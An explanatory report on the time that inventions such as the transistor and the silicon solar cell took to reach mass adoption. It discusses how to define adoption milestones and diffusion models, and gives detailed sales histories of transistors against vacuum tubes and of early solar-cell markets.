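# From invention to mass adoption: how long transistors, solar cells, lithium-ion batteries and LEDs took, and what the delays mean for forecasting

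## What counts as the delay between invention and mass adoption?

Many technologies now in everyday use existed as working laboratory devices for decades before most people owned one. Physicists at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, demonstrated the transistor in 1947, and another team there made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Transistors took over most electronics within about a generation, but solar cells remained a minor source of electricity for roughly half a century. The rechargeable lithium-ion battery and the light-emitting diode (LED), a lamp made from a small solid crystal, also took a long time to be widely adopted. Historians, economists and engineers study such delays, partly because forecasters want to know how soon a laboratory invention might matter.

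A figure for the delay between invention and mass adoption means little unless we know which events mark its start and end, and researchers disagree about both. For example, Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, estimate the formative phase of the American car, the early period in which firms work out designs, production and first markets before rapid growth. The phase lasted 23 years (1888 to 1911) by their preferred markers, but 82 years (1873 to 1955) if measured from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end.

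### Five events

The five events that matter most are the discovery of a physical effect, the first working device, market introduction, the first large market and widespread adoption. They usually come in that order, though the boundaries between them are not always clear.

A discovery often comes long before a useful product. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) point out in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* that researchers had established by the late 1870s that light could produce electricity in selenium (the photovoltaic effect), about 75 years before the silicon cell. Even that date is debatable, since Edmond Becquerel had seen light drive a current in a liquid cell in 1839.

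In this report, the invention is the first laboratory device that works on the same principle as the product later sold. *Dynamics of Energy Technologies and Global Change* (Grubler, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1999) instead defines invention as the creation of an idea and calls its first practical application "innovation". Gross and colleagues try to date inventions from the first laboratory test, but they make exceptions. They date nuclear power from a British committee's proposal of 1941, and the lithium-ion battery from 1979, when there was a new electrode but not yet a complete battery. They date LED lighting from the Japanese firm Nichia's efficient blue and green LEDs of 1992, although red LEDs had been on sale since the 1960s.

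The choice of starting date can change the measured delay by decades. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) gives three possible starting dates for air conditioning: 1885, when Nikola Tesla's electric motors made the oscillating fan possible; 1902, when Willis Carrier built the first modern system; and 1947, when an affordable mass-produced unit appeared. A quarter of Americans had air conditioning by 1963, so the delay to that point is 78, 61 or 16 years.

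The year of market introduction, when a product using the invention first goes on sale, depends partly on which product researchers count. Bell Laboratories had a solar module powering telephone lines in Georgia in 1955, and commercial uses followed. Gross and colleagues nevertheless date the market introduction of solar power to 1991, because they were studying grid-connected panels and Germany began a programme that year to put them on private roofs. For cars they chose 1908, the year of Ford's Model T, two decades after Karl Benz had begun selling cars in series. Bento and Wilson prefer the first product that starts a continuing series, because manufacturers learn little from one-off sales. Their rule dates the start of wind power in Denmark to 1977, though a Danish turbine was in use in 1891.

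The delay also depends on the country. Large power stations that combine gas and steam turbines went on sale in Japan and France in 1970, but Britain, where European rules restricted burning gas for electricity, had none in operation until the early 1990s.

A new technology often sells first in a niche market, a small group of buyers who pay more because they value one advantage highly. Grubler and colleagues mention remote mountain huts, where a solar panel was expensive but still cheaper than a wire to the grid. They put the niche stage at up to 5% of the market and the stage of rapid spread at 5 to 50%. The first large market, meaning the first with enough demand to sustain volume production, appears somewhere around that boundary. It is harder to decide whether demand created by a government counts. The German roof programme paid 70% of the cost of about 2,100 installations, which together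 had a capacity of only 5.3 megawatts. It could be classed as a market or as a subsidised demonstration. Military orders are also hard to classify, since armed forces may pay prices no household would consider.

Widespread adoption means use beyond such special markets. It is the most contested of these events, and the usual shape of growth helps explain why.

### The S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users once it is on the market. The share of those users who have adopted it usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling.

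The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* appeared in 1962, explained the S-curve of adoption by differences between people. A few adventurous buyers go first, and others follow once they have seen the result. The business school IMD gives the usual sizes of Rogers's groups as 2.5% innovators, 13.5% early adopters, 34% early majority, 34% late majority and 16% laggards, but warns that these proportions are not a rigid formula. Other theories produce the same curve. In the "epidemic" account, a lack of information holds people back, and information spreads by contact. In the "probit" account, firms differ in aims and skills, so the new product becomes worth buying at different times for different firms. A good fit to an S-curve therefore doesn't show why people adopted.

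The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) traces to population biology. There it describes a population whose percentage growth is nearly constant at first and then falls towards zero as numbers approach what the environment can support. Wilson (2012), in *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies*, writes it as

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

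where y is the amount in use at time t, K is the ceiling, b is the growth rate while use is still far below the ceiling, and t₀ is the moment when use reaches half the ceiling and the yearly additions are largest. The letter e stands for the constant 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

On a logistic curve, the ratio of adoption so far to adoption still to come, y / (K − y), grows by the same factor, e^b, every year. The ratio is 1 to 99 at 1% of the ceiling and 1 to 1 at 50%, so going from 1% to 50% requires a 99-fold increase. With b = 0.3 a year, that takes ln 99 / 0.3, or about 15 years. Going from 10% (1 to 9) to 90% (9 to 1) requires an 81-fold increase and takes ln 81 / 0.3, also about 15 years. Wilson uses this 10-to-90% span as a standard measure of how long diffusion lasts.

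| Years since reaching 1% | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.05% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 25 | 95% |

In the early rows, use grows by about 35% a year and doubles about every 28 months, but hardly anyone would notice. The technology takes ten years to go from 0.05% to 1%, and in the ten years that begin at year 10 it goes from 17% to 80%. Observers can feel that a stagnant technology has suddenly taken off even if neither the growth rate b nor the product has changed between those decades.

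Early data are a poor guide to the ceiling, K, which makes forecasting with this formula risky. While y is small, the curve is practically a plain exponential and looks the same whether K is large or small. Wilson accepted a fitted curve only if the data had already reached 60% of the estimated ceiling, which in the example happens almost 17 years after the 1% mark. Wilson left out solar power and mobile phones because they were still too early in their growth. The ceiling can also rise, because costs tend to fall as cumulative production grows (Wright's law) and a cheaper product has more possible buyers.

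The other caution is that a logistic curve has no starting point. Traced back in time, it approaches zero but never reaches it, so nobody can read the date of an invention from it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass partly solved this problem in 1969. His model, as described in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives the yearly increase in the share of adopters F as (1 − F)(p + qF), where p is the pull of the product on people who decide for themselves and q is the influence of those who already have it. If p is above zero, adoption can start from nothing on the day of launch. If p is zero, the formula reduces to the logistic. Neither model covers the years between the laboratory and the shop. Some products never reach mass adoption. Langrené and colleagues retell Rogers's story of the Dvorak keyboard, a more convenient layout from 1932 that few typists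 have ever taken up.

### Where widespread adoption begins

The S-curve has no natural point at which a technology becomes "widespread", so each researcher picks one.

| Who | Threshold | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bento and Wilson, preferred marker | 2.5% | potential adopters |
| Bento and Wilson, alternative marker | 10% | the technology's own eventual saturation level |
| Rogers, early majority | about 15 to 50% | people who will eventually adopt |
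| Gross and colleagues | 20% | the technology's own peak number in use |
| Smil | 25% | world energy supply |

Bento and Wilson deliberately set low thresholds because they wanted to identify the end of the formative phase. Gross and colleagues wanted to identify the point at which a technology is common but not yet everywhere. They concede that there is "no 'right answer'" and that they could have chosen 15% or even 50%.

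On the example curve, adoption reaches 2.5% about 3 years after the 1% mark, 10% after 8, 25% after 12 and 50% after 15, so the choice among these thresholds changes the delay by at most about 12 years. Most of the larger disagreements come from the right-hand column or the choice of starting date.

The date of mass adoption depends on the denominator, as the car shows. Car ownership passed 2.5% of American households in 1911, and cumulative production reached 10% of its eventual total in 1937. By the measure of Gross and colleagues, the car became widespread only in 1954, when there were 53 million household vehicles on American roads, a fifth of the 258 million in 2014. Few Americans would have considered cars new by then. The late date surprised Gross and colleagues, who attributed it to growth in population and incomes, which kept the number of cars rising for most of the century.

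The same method can err in the other direction for young technologies, by dating adoption too early. When use is still rising, Gross and colleagues take the latest figure as the peak. German solar capacity was 39.3 gigawatts in 2015, so by this method it passed 20% of its peak in 2009. Any capacity added since 2015 raises the 20% threshold and can push that date later. The method also doesn't show how important a technology became. A power source that never supplied more than 1% of a country's electricity would still pass 20% of its own peak.

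The energy historian Vaclav Smil avoids that weakness by measuring against all the energy the world uses, a very demanding standard. In *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* (Scientific American, 2014), he starts counting only once a fuel has reached 5% of world supply. Coal took 35 years to go from there to 25%, oil took 40 and natural gas took about 55. By Sovacool's reckoning, coal took more than 500 years if the count starts with the first commercial mines in England.

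How long French nuclear power took to be adopted depends on what is counted and from when. Gross and colleagues count 39 years, from the British proposal of 1941 to 1980, when French capacity reached a fifth of its peak. Sovacool lists it among the fast transitions, with 11 years from 1% to 25% of the national market. Nuclear power has never reached Smil's threshold of 25% of world energy. All of these figures can be right at once, but Sovacool complains that most analysts don't make their choices transparent.

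### Sales and stock

"Market share" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to what people buy this year or to what they already own. For durable goods, the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a household appliance lasts exactly 15 years and total sales are steady, so owners replace one fifteenth of the stock each year. If every buyer switched to a new type overnight, it would make up 100% of sales at once but only 7% of appliances in use after a year, and half after seven and a half years. If its share of sales instead climbed gradually along the example curve, it would make up about 15% of the stock when it reached half of sales. At 90% of sales, it would still be just short of half the stock, and it would need nearly ten more years to reach 90% of the stock.

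Brazil's flex-fuel cars, which run on any mixture of petrol and ethanol, went from 17% of new car sales in 2004 to 90% in 2009. Sovacool calls this perhaps the fastest energy transition on record, but adds that this depends on what one counts. The percentages cover only new cars, and most cars sold before 2004 were presumably still on the road, using the same fuel as before.

Market growth can also cause such gaps. Lithium-ion batteries reached half of all rechargeable battery sales in 1998, yet Gross and colleagues date their widespread use to 2006. Consumer batteries last only two or three years, so slow replacement can't explain the eight-year difference. The 20% threshold is measured against the capacity in use in 2016, which was several times that of 2006. The sales date is more useful to a manufacturer, but anyone interested in electricity saved, fuel burned or habits changed needs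 the date based on stock.

### Semiconductors and the junction

Transistors, solar cells and LEDs all rest on the same piece of physics. (The lithium-ion battery does not; it stores energy by moving charged lithium atoms between two electrodes.)

A metal conducts electricity because some of its electrons move freely. In an insulator such as glass, the atoms hold nearly all their electrons in place. A semiconductor lies between the two, and silicon is the best-known example. Its electrons sit in the bonds between atoms, but moderate energy from heat or light can free some of them. Each electron that leaves a bond leaves a gap, called a hole. A neighbouring electron can move into the hole and leave another where it came from, so the hole moves through the crystal like a positive charge.

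Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers dope it, adding tiny amounts of another element. A silicon atom has four outer electrons for bonding. Phosphorus has five, so each phosphorus atom contributes a spare electron, and the material becomes n-type, for negative. Boron has three, so each boron atom leaves a hole, and the material becomes p-type, for positive. One foreign atom in a million is enough to change the conductivity greatly.

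The useful electrical behavior occurs at the junction where a p-type region meets an n-type region inside one crystal. Electrons from the n side move across and fill holes on the p side. This leaves the n side of the boundary slightly positive and the p side slightly negative, which creates an electric field that stops further electrons from crossing. A voltage applied in one direction overcomes this barrier and lets current flow, while a voltage in the other direction strengthens the barrier and blocks almost all current. A device with one such junction is called a diode.

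In a solar cell, light knocks electrons loose near the junction, and the electric field there sweeps electrons and holes to opposite sides before they can recombine, which drives a current through an external circuit. An LED reverses the process. A voltage pushes electrons and holes together at the junction, and they release energy as light when they recombine. The colour of the light depends on the material. Silicon turns nearly all of this energy into heat, so LED makers had to learn to grow other crystals, mostly compounds of gallium.

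Bell Laboratories built its first transistor in 1947 and developed the junction transistor in the years that followed. The junction transistor has two junctions back to back, formed in one version by a very thin p-type layer between two n-type regions. A small current into the thin layer lowers the barrier and lets a much larger current pass between the outer regions. A weak signal can control a strong one, so the device can work as an amplifier, or as a switch if the current is turned fully on and off. Vacuum tubes already did both jobs, using a hot filament inside an evacuated glass bulb.

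## How did the transistor displace the vacuum tube?

The vacuum tube's main weakness was its hot filament, which drew power whenever the equipment was on and eventually burned out. That was tolerable in a radio with a handful of tubes, but the ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1946, had 17,468 of them and consumed 174 kilowatts. Mervin Kelly, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, wanted to replace the slow mechanical relays in telephone exchanges with electronic switches. According to *Sic Transit Transistor*, an article in *Invention & Technology*, the obstacle was that these would have needed huge banks of hot tubes, each liable to fail after a few months.

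Few other customers were looking for a replacement. American manufacturers sold 383 million receiving tubes in 1950, at an average of 65 cents each, according to trade association figures in The Radio Annual (1964). (Receiving tubes are the small tubes that went into radios, televisions and similar equipment. The term excludes television picture tubes and high-power tubes.)

### The point-contact transistor

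Proposals for a solid amplifier were already two decades old. In 1925 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed the first of several patents on what engineers now call the field effect. An electric field applied through the surface of a semiconductor should change the number of mobile charges inside, and therefore how well it conducts. A weak signal could then control a strong current. The principle was sound, but every attempt to build such a device had failed.

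Ross, later president of Bell Laboratories, describes in *The Foundation of the Silicon Age* what followed there. Kelly set up a semiconductor group in the summer of 1945, with William Shockley as one of its two leaders. The group's field-effect experiments also failed, and John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, proposed that this was because charges trapped at the surface of the crystal were shielding the interior from the field.

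Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain were following up this idea when they found another way to amplify a signal. On 16 December 1947 Brattain pressed two strips of gold foil, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, onto a piece of germanium. One contact injected holes into the n-type crystal, and the other, with the opposite voltage, collected them and delivered more power than the first had taken in. Bell spent six months on patents and further tests before announcing the transistor on 30 June 1948, and The New York Times reported the announcement on page 46.

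Bell's later devices used two fine wires instead of the foil, hence the name "point-contact transistor". These transistors were noisy, easy to overload, limited in frequency and easily contaminated, and at first only about 20% worked. Waving a hand near some of them changed what the test screen showed. Even a good one didn't behave like a tube, so engineers had to redesign their circuits to use it. By 1952 Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) and a few other firms had made only about 90,000, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, and sold most of them to the military.

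### The junction transistor and Bell's licences

The transistor that eventually spread was a different design, the junction transistor. Shockley had worked out its theory by late January 1948. The next month John Shive, also at Bell, put contacts on opposite faces of a germanium slice 0.1 millimetres thick and still got amplification. The path around the surface was too long to explain this, so the current must have gone through the body of the crystal, as Shockley's theory required.

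Building a junction transistor took another two years because it needed much better crystals. Germanium normally solidifies as a mass of small crystals, and injected charges are lost at the flaws between them. In 1948 Gordon Teal and John Little dipped a small seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly pulled it out. The melt froze onto the seed in the same orientation, so the rod became a single crystal. In April 1950 Shockley, Teal and Morgan Sparks changed the doping as the crystal grew, producing an n-type rod with a thin p-type layer inside. They cut it into transistors, which performed largely as the theory predicted.

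The material also had to be very pure. *The Transistor in Industry* (Dukat, 1956), written by a manager at Raytheon, one of the largest early transistor makers, put the standard for germanium at about one part impurity in a billion. Chemical analysis could not detect so little, so manufacturers checked purity by measuring electrical resistance. They reached this purity by zone refining, in which a heater moves slowly along a rod and melts one short zone at a time. Most impurities tend to stay in the liquid as the material behind the heater freezes, so the moving zone carries them towards the end of the rod, which the manufacturer cuts off. Repeating the process makes the rest purer.

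The grown-junction transistor was hard to manufacture. It wasted costly germanium, and workers had to find its thin middle layer with a wire under a microscope. In 1952 John Saby of General Electric announced the alloy transistor, the first design that was easy to manufacture. It was made by melting dots of indium into both sides of a thin slice of n-type germanium. The indium turned the germanium beneath each dot p-type and left an n-type layer between them. Workers could process many alloy transistors at once, and the design was the industry's main type for some years.

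General Electric could enter this business because AT&T shared its transistor technology. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, attributes this largely to an antitrust suit the US Justice Department filed in 1949. The suit made AT&T reluctant to enter a new line of business, and perhaps also to attract attention by charging high prices for components or licences. The armed forces also wanted the knowledge to spread. In September 1951 Bell held a symposium for about 300 people from industry, the military and universities. A second one, in 1952, taught production methods to firms that had paid a $25,000 licence fee, although much of the advice concerned point-contact transistors and soon became obsolete. After settling the suit in 1956, AT&T licensed its semiconductor patents to any interested firm at nominal rates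 and asked for access to the licensees' patents in return.

By then, according to Dukat, more than sixty companies had helped to develop the transistor. Many had no tube business to protect. Mowery reports that new firms, such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild, made 63% of American semiconductor sales in 1959, although they received only 22% of federal research contracts. Texas Instruments led the industry from 1957 until 1985, according to *The growth and decline of the semiconductor industry within the U.K. 1950-1985* (Morris, 1994). RCA, General Electric and Sylvania still made nearly all American receiving tubes in the early 1970s, but General Electric was the only one of them among the five largest semiconductor makers in Morris's ranking for 1966.

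### Silicon, diffusion and the planar process

Germanium transistors worked well in a living room but poorly in a hot engine bay or missile. Freeing an electron takes 0.67 electronvolts in germanium and 1.1 in silicon, so heat frees electrons more easily in germanium. Even at room temperature, a germanium junction that should block current leaks far more than a silicon one. Dukat put the practical limit for most uses at about 65°C for germanium and 135°C for silicon.

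Silicon was much harder to work with than germanium. It melts at 1,415°C, almost 500 degrees higher, and when molten it attacked the quartz containers in which manufacturers purified germanium. In 1953 Henry Theuerer of Bell purified silicon without a container by holding a rod upright and melting one short zone of it, which surface tension kept in place. By then Teal had moved to Texas Instruments, where he made the first silicon transistor in 1954.

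That year a silicon transistor sold for $23.95 and a germanium one for $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Dukat explained that the purified materials cost about the same, but manufacturers threw away much of each crystal, and they could recover the scrap cheaply if it was germanium but hardly at all if it was silicon. He doubted that silicon would ever be used much in home entertainment, though the military would pay for its wider temperature range.

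Speed was a problem for both materials. Charges cross a transistor's middle layer fairly slowly, so a fast transistor needs a very thin middle layer. In an alloy transistor, this layer is the part of the crystal left between two melted dots, and manufacturers could not reliably make it thinner than about 10 micrometres. That limited alloy transistors to about 10 megahertz, which was enough for ordinary radio but far below the roughly 200 megahertz used by some television stations. Diffusion gave better control over the layer's thickness. The manufacturer heats the crystal in a vapour of the doping element, whose atoms enter the crystal to a depth set by the temperature and time. In 1954 Charles Lee of Bell used diffusion to make a germanium transistor with a middle layer 1 micrometre thick, which worked at up to 500 megahertz.

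Silicon eventually displaced germanium because of how it could be doped by diffusion. In 1955 Carl Frosch and Link Derick, also at Bell, found that a thin layer of silicon dioxide, which forms readily on hot silicon, keeps certain doping elements out. Manufacturers could etch small windows in the oxide so that the dopant entered only there, and they could use a light-sensitive coating to print the pattern of windows almost like a photograph. Nobody found a comparable mask for germanium. By 1972 American sales were $294 million for silicon transistors and $35 million for germanium ones, according to Electronics' *1974 Market Forecast* (1974).

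Humidity ruined many early transistors, although enthusiasts had promised that they would never wear out. Manufacturers had to seal them in airtight packages, using methods borrowed from tube making. In late 1957 or early 1958, Jean Hoerni of Fairchild proposed leaving the oxide mask in place after diffusion to cover and protect the junctions. This planar process also produced many flat transistors on one slice of silicon.

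Since the transistors were already side by side, it made little sense to cut them apart and wire them together again. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a complete circuit on one piece of germanium in 1958, but he connected the parts by hand. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild showed how the planar process could make the whole integrated circuit, or chip, including its connections.

### The first buyers

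The military was the first large customer. The US Army Signal Corps had portable radios that drained their batteries quickly and broke in extreme heat and cold, and by 1949 it was making transistors on a very small scale. By 1953 the armed services were paying for half of Bell's transistor research. They also funded pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA, and supported a large Western Electric factory in Pennsylvania.

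The government bought 38% of all American semiconductor shipments by value in 1955, when they totalled $40 million. It bought 36% in each of the next two years, 39% in 1958, 45% in 1959 and 48% in 1960, when shipments totalled $542 million. These figures cover diodes and other semiconductors as well as transistors, and History of Computer Communications puts the government's share of transistors alone much higher. The government's share was smaller by number of devices, because the military bought more expensive ones. In the first half of 1959 it bought 42% of semiconductors by value but only 24% by number, according to Commerce Department figures in Television Digest (1959). It paid an average of $3.27 per device, compared with $1.44 for civilian buyers.

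Transistors first reached civilians in hearing aids. In December 1952 the American firm Sonotone announced a $229.50 hearing aid with one transistor and two tubes. It was no smaller than earlier models but used less battery power. In 1953 another firm, Maico, sold a hearing aid with three Raytheon transistors and no tubes. Transistors then cost more than $8 each, about five times as much as comparable tubes, but by one estimate the wearer saved the difference on batteries within a year. Three-quarters of hearing aids contained transistors in 1953, and 97% used only transistors in 1954. (These must be shares of sales, not of hearing aids in use.) Annual sales of hearing aids rose from 225,000 to 335,000. At three transistors each, 335,000 hearing aids would have needed about a million transistors, and manufacturers sold only 1.3 million for all purposes in 1954.

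Portable radios came next, and buyers again paid extra for small size and long battery life. The Regency TR-1, with four germanium transistors from Texas Instruments, went on sale in October 1954 for $49.95 and sold over 100,000 units, according to *1952* in the Computer History Museum's semiconductor timeline. At that year's average factory price, four transistors would have cost about $15.50, nearly a third of the radio's price, though Regency presumably got a discount. By 1963, Japanese firms were exporting transistor radios at an average price of $7.89, Television Digest (1963) reported.

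Where customers didn't care about size or battery life, transistors spread much more slowly. A car has a large battery, so manufacturers in the mid-1950s built hybrid radios, with tubes in most stages and a transistor only for the final output. In televisions the space saved hardly mattered, and no transistor on sale could handle the circuits that used most of the power. Dukat expected television sets to use transistors only when they could match tubes on cost. In mid-1961 Sony was about to sell a battery-powered transistor set in New York, according to Television Digest (1961), but its screen measured only 8½ inches. Tube makers were also improving their product, and RCA brought out the Nuvistor, a miniature tube that Electronics World's *Tiny Vacuum Tube Rivals Transistor* (1959) presented as a competitor.

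In computers, the transistor's advantages in power use and reliability grew with the number of parts. Researchers at Manchester University demonstrated a small transistor computer in November 1953. Bell's TRADIC, built for the US Air Force in 1954, had about 700 transistors and over 10,000 diodes and ran on less than 100 watts. Commercial machines took several more years, and sources disagree about which came first. Invention & Technology dates IBM's first transistor computer on the market to 1955, but the more detailed chronology in History of Computer Communications dates IBM's announcement of its 7070 to September 1958.

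In 1956, IBM's rival Sperry Rand predicted that magnetic amplifiers, which switch current by magnetising small iron or ferrite cores, would make both tubes and transistors obsolete. It didn't introduce a transistor computer until December 1961. Most of the industry moved sooner, and by 1960 new computer designs were fully transistorised, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. These machines used large numbers of transistors, and IBM became the largest customer of every semiconductor company.

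### When transistors overtook tubes

Until the late 1950s, all these markets together were tiny compared with the tube industry. In 1955 transistor makers sold 3.6 million units, about as many as tube makers sold every two working days. The table follows both products over the next thirteen years. Up to 1962, its transistor figures come from the trade association, as reported by Dukat, Television Digest (1960) and, for 1961 and 1962, a later issue of Television Digest. The tube figures for those years come from The Radio Annual. From 1966, both sets come from the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971), which relied largely on data from the same association.

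| Year | Transistors sold (millions) | Value ($ millions) | Average price | Receiving tubes sold (millions) | Value ($ millions) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1.3 | 5 | $3.89 | 385 | 276 | $0.72 |
| 1955 | 3.6 | 12 | $3.36 | 480 | 358 | $0.75 |
| 1959 | 36 (to June) | 100 (to June) | $2.77 | 433 | 369 | $0.85 |
| 1960 | 60 (to June) | 153 (to June) | $2.53 | 393 | 332 | $0.84 |
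| 1961 | 173 (to November) | 275 (to November) | $1.59 | 375 | 311 | $0.83 |
| 1962 | 221 (to November) | 267 (to November) | $1.21 | 361 | 302 | $0.83 |
| 1966 | 706 | 463 | $0.66 | 361 | 444 | $1.23 |
| 1967 | 584 | 390 | $0.67 | 271 | 289 | $1.07 |
| 1968 | 546 | 357 | $0.65 | 254 | 262 | $1.03 |

The average price of a transistor fell by less than a fifth between 1955 and early 1959, although yearly sales had grown about twentyfold. This was probably partly because buyers had shifted toward costly silicon and high-power types, which had hardly existed in 1954. The average price then more than halved in about three years. In the first eleven months of 1962, manufacturers sold 28% more transistors than in the same months of 1961 but earned 3% less from them. A transistor still cost nearly 50% more than a tube in 1962, but by 1966 it was cheaper.

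Through the first eleven months of 1962, transistor sales were on pace for about 240 million for the year, two-thirds of the number of tubes sold. By 1966, almost two transistors were sold for every tube. If transistor sales grew at a steady rate in between, they passed 361 million in 1964. These are counts of parts, so they don't show that transistors replaced tubes one for one. Many transistors went into products that nobody would have built with tubes.

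It is less certain when transistors overtook tubes in sales value. Transistor sales were worth slightly less than tube sales in 1962 and slightly more in 1966, but the two tube figures aren't quite comparable. Tube makers sold the same number in both years, but the recorded value rose by almost half. The Tariff Commission calculated its values from Commerce Department estimates of average prices, which may account for some of the increase. At 1962 prices, the tubes sold in 1966 would have been worth only about $300 million, and transistors would have overtaken them well before that year. Either way, transistors overtook tubes between 1962 and 1966, and by 1967 their sales were worth a third more.

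Other definitions give earlier dates. In 1959, shipments of all semiconductors, including diodes, came to $396 million, compared with $369 million for receiving tubes, although the tube industry would still have been well ahead if picture tubes and high-power tubes were included. Tube sales also included many replacements. In 1955 manufacturers sold 289 million tubes for new equipment and 151 million as spares. By 1962 sales for new equipment had fallen by a third, to 190 million, while sales of spares had fallen by only a ninth, because millions of older radios and televisions still needed them. Transistor sales matched sales of tubes for new equipment in about 1961 and clearly exceeded them in 1962, at least two years before they passed total tube sales.

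Television kept the tube in production even longer. In 1968 the average colour set imported into the United States contained 20 tubes and the average black-and-white set 12, according to the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Mounts* (1974). By 1972 the averages were 9 for colour sets and 10 for black-and-white sets. American manufacturers shipped 160 million receiving tubes that year, 25 years after the transistor's invention.

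By then the separate transistor was itself in decline. American shipments fell after 1966, partly because firms had moved assembly to places such as Hong Kong and Mexico and were importing the transistors for about 10 cents each, and partly because of integrated circuits, or chips. As with transistors earlier, the government's share of chip purchases fell as the market grew, from all of the $4 million worth shipped in 1962 to 37% of the $312 million shipped in 1968. In 1972 American customers bought $774 million of chips and $445 million of separate transistors.

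### One invention, several lags

Counted from December 1947, the transistor's lags run from 5 to 20 years.

| Event | Year | Years after December 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| First transistor hearing aid on sale | 1952 | 5 |
| 97% of hearing aids use only transistors | 1954 | 7 |
| All semiconductors pass receiving tubes in value | 1959 | 12 |
| New computer designs fully transistorised | 1960 | about 12 |
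| Transistors pass tubes sold for new equipment, in units | 1961 or 1962 | about 14 |
| Transistors pass all receiving tubes, in units | 1963 to 1966, probably 1964 | about 17 |
| Transistors pass all receiving tubes, in value | 1963 to 1966 | 16 to 19 |
| Transistors a third ahead of tubes in value | 1967 | 20 |

Most of the transistors in the table were junction devices. Counting from April 1950, when Bell made the first working junction transistor, would shorten each lag by more than two years. Starting from Lilienfeld's first patent application would add 22 years, but the transistors that replaced tubes in hearing aids and early computers did not use the field effect he described. Bell researchers learned only in 1959 that a carefully grown oxide layer could keep surface charges from blocking the field effect.

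## Why did solar cells need half a century to become a major source of electricity?

The silicon solar cell came from the same laboratory as the transistor and used the same kind of junction, but it faced a much cheaper competitor. Early hearing-aid makers paid about five times as much for a transistor as for a tube, while the first solar electricity cost hundreds of times as much as grid electricity and was no better for anyone already connected to the grid. Solar cells therefore sold for decades mainly to customers the grid couldn't reach, and then to those whom governments subsidised. They first supplied 1% of the world's electricity in 2015, 61 years after Bell announced them, and 5% in 2023.

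### From selenium to silicon

In 1883, a few years after physicists found that light could produce a current in selenium, the New Yorker Charles Fritts built the first solar module by coating selenium with a thin layer of gold. He expected it to compete with Thomas Edison's coal-fired power stations, according to Invention & Technology's *Solar Power*. But selenium turned very little of the sunlight's energy into electricity. Estimates of that share, called the efficiency, are about a tenth of 1% (*Solar Power*), less than half of 1% (CleanTechnica, 2014) and around 1% (EBSCO's *Bell Scientists Develop the Photovoltaic Cell*). E. D. Wilson, an engineer at Westinghouse, thought efficiency would have to rise at least fiftyfold before solar cells could interest practical engineers.

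Bell became interested in solar cells because the dry batteries in its telephone systems soon failed in tropical climates. Daryl Chapin began looking for another power source in 1952 and tried selenium without success. In 1953 his colleague Gerald Pearson shone a lamp on silicon that the chemist Calvin Fuller had doped for other work. The silicon was almost six times as efficient as any earlier solar cell, according to AltEnergyMag's *From Selenium to Silicon and Beyond* (2014). The three men spent more than a year improving the cell and presented the result on 25 April 1954.

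A June 1954 *Scientific American* news report, reprinted in Musser's *Celebrating the birth of the solar cell*, describes how the inventors made the cell. They heated a strip of n-type silicon about the size of a razor blade in a gas containing boron, which turned the surface p-type to a depth of less than a ten-thousandth of an inch (2.5 micrometres). The layer had to be thin because when light frees electrons too far from the junction, they fall back into holes and add nothing to the current. With a shallow junction under the whole surface, the entire strip produced current.

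The cell was 6% efficient, so a square metre of cells would have produced about 60 watts in full sunlight, which delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre. Bell had set 6% as the target for its telephone equipment, according to SPIE's *Gerald Pearson*, and Chapin calculated that an ideal silicon cell could reach 23%. Much of the remaining energy is unavoidably lost because some photons have too little energy to free an electron from silicon, while others have more than enough and the surplus becomes heat.

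Cost was the main obstacle. In 1956 a one-watt cell cost $286, and Chapin calculated that a homeowner would need 5,000 watts of cells, costing $1,430,000, to power an average house. In a sunny place, a watt of cells generates roughly 2 kilowatt-hours a year, or 40 over 20 years, so each kilowatt-hour would have cost about $7 before interest and batteries for the night. American households were then paying less than 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for grid electricity.

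AltEnergyMag also blames the Eisenhower administration's promotion of nuclear energy, which excited the public more than solar power did. Perlin's *Saved By the Space Race* describes how RCA demonstrated a silicon "atomic battery" in 1954 with the blinds closed, because daylight would have produced more power than the radioactive strontium inside it. But solar power cost more than 200 times as much as grid electricity, so it had little chance of a mass market under any energy policy. According to Icon, Pearson called Bell's 1955 trial on telephone lines in Georgia "a huge technical success, but a financial failure". At first, the cell succeeded commercially only in toys and transistor radios.

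### Satellites, oil rigs and calculators

Hans Ziegler, a power specialist at the US Army Signal Corps, visited Bell to assess the cell and decided that it suited a secret project to build a satellite. A satellite's batteries would run down in two or three weeks, while weather never interrupts sunlight above the atmosphere. The Navy, which ran the launch, considered solar power unproven but agreed, under pressure from civilian scientists, to carry both solar cells and batteries. Vanguard 1 reached orbit on 17 March 1958 with six cells that together produced one watt. Its batteries lasted 19 days according to a newspaper report cited by Perlin, but three months according to IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites*. The solar-powered transmitter worked until 1964.

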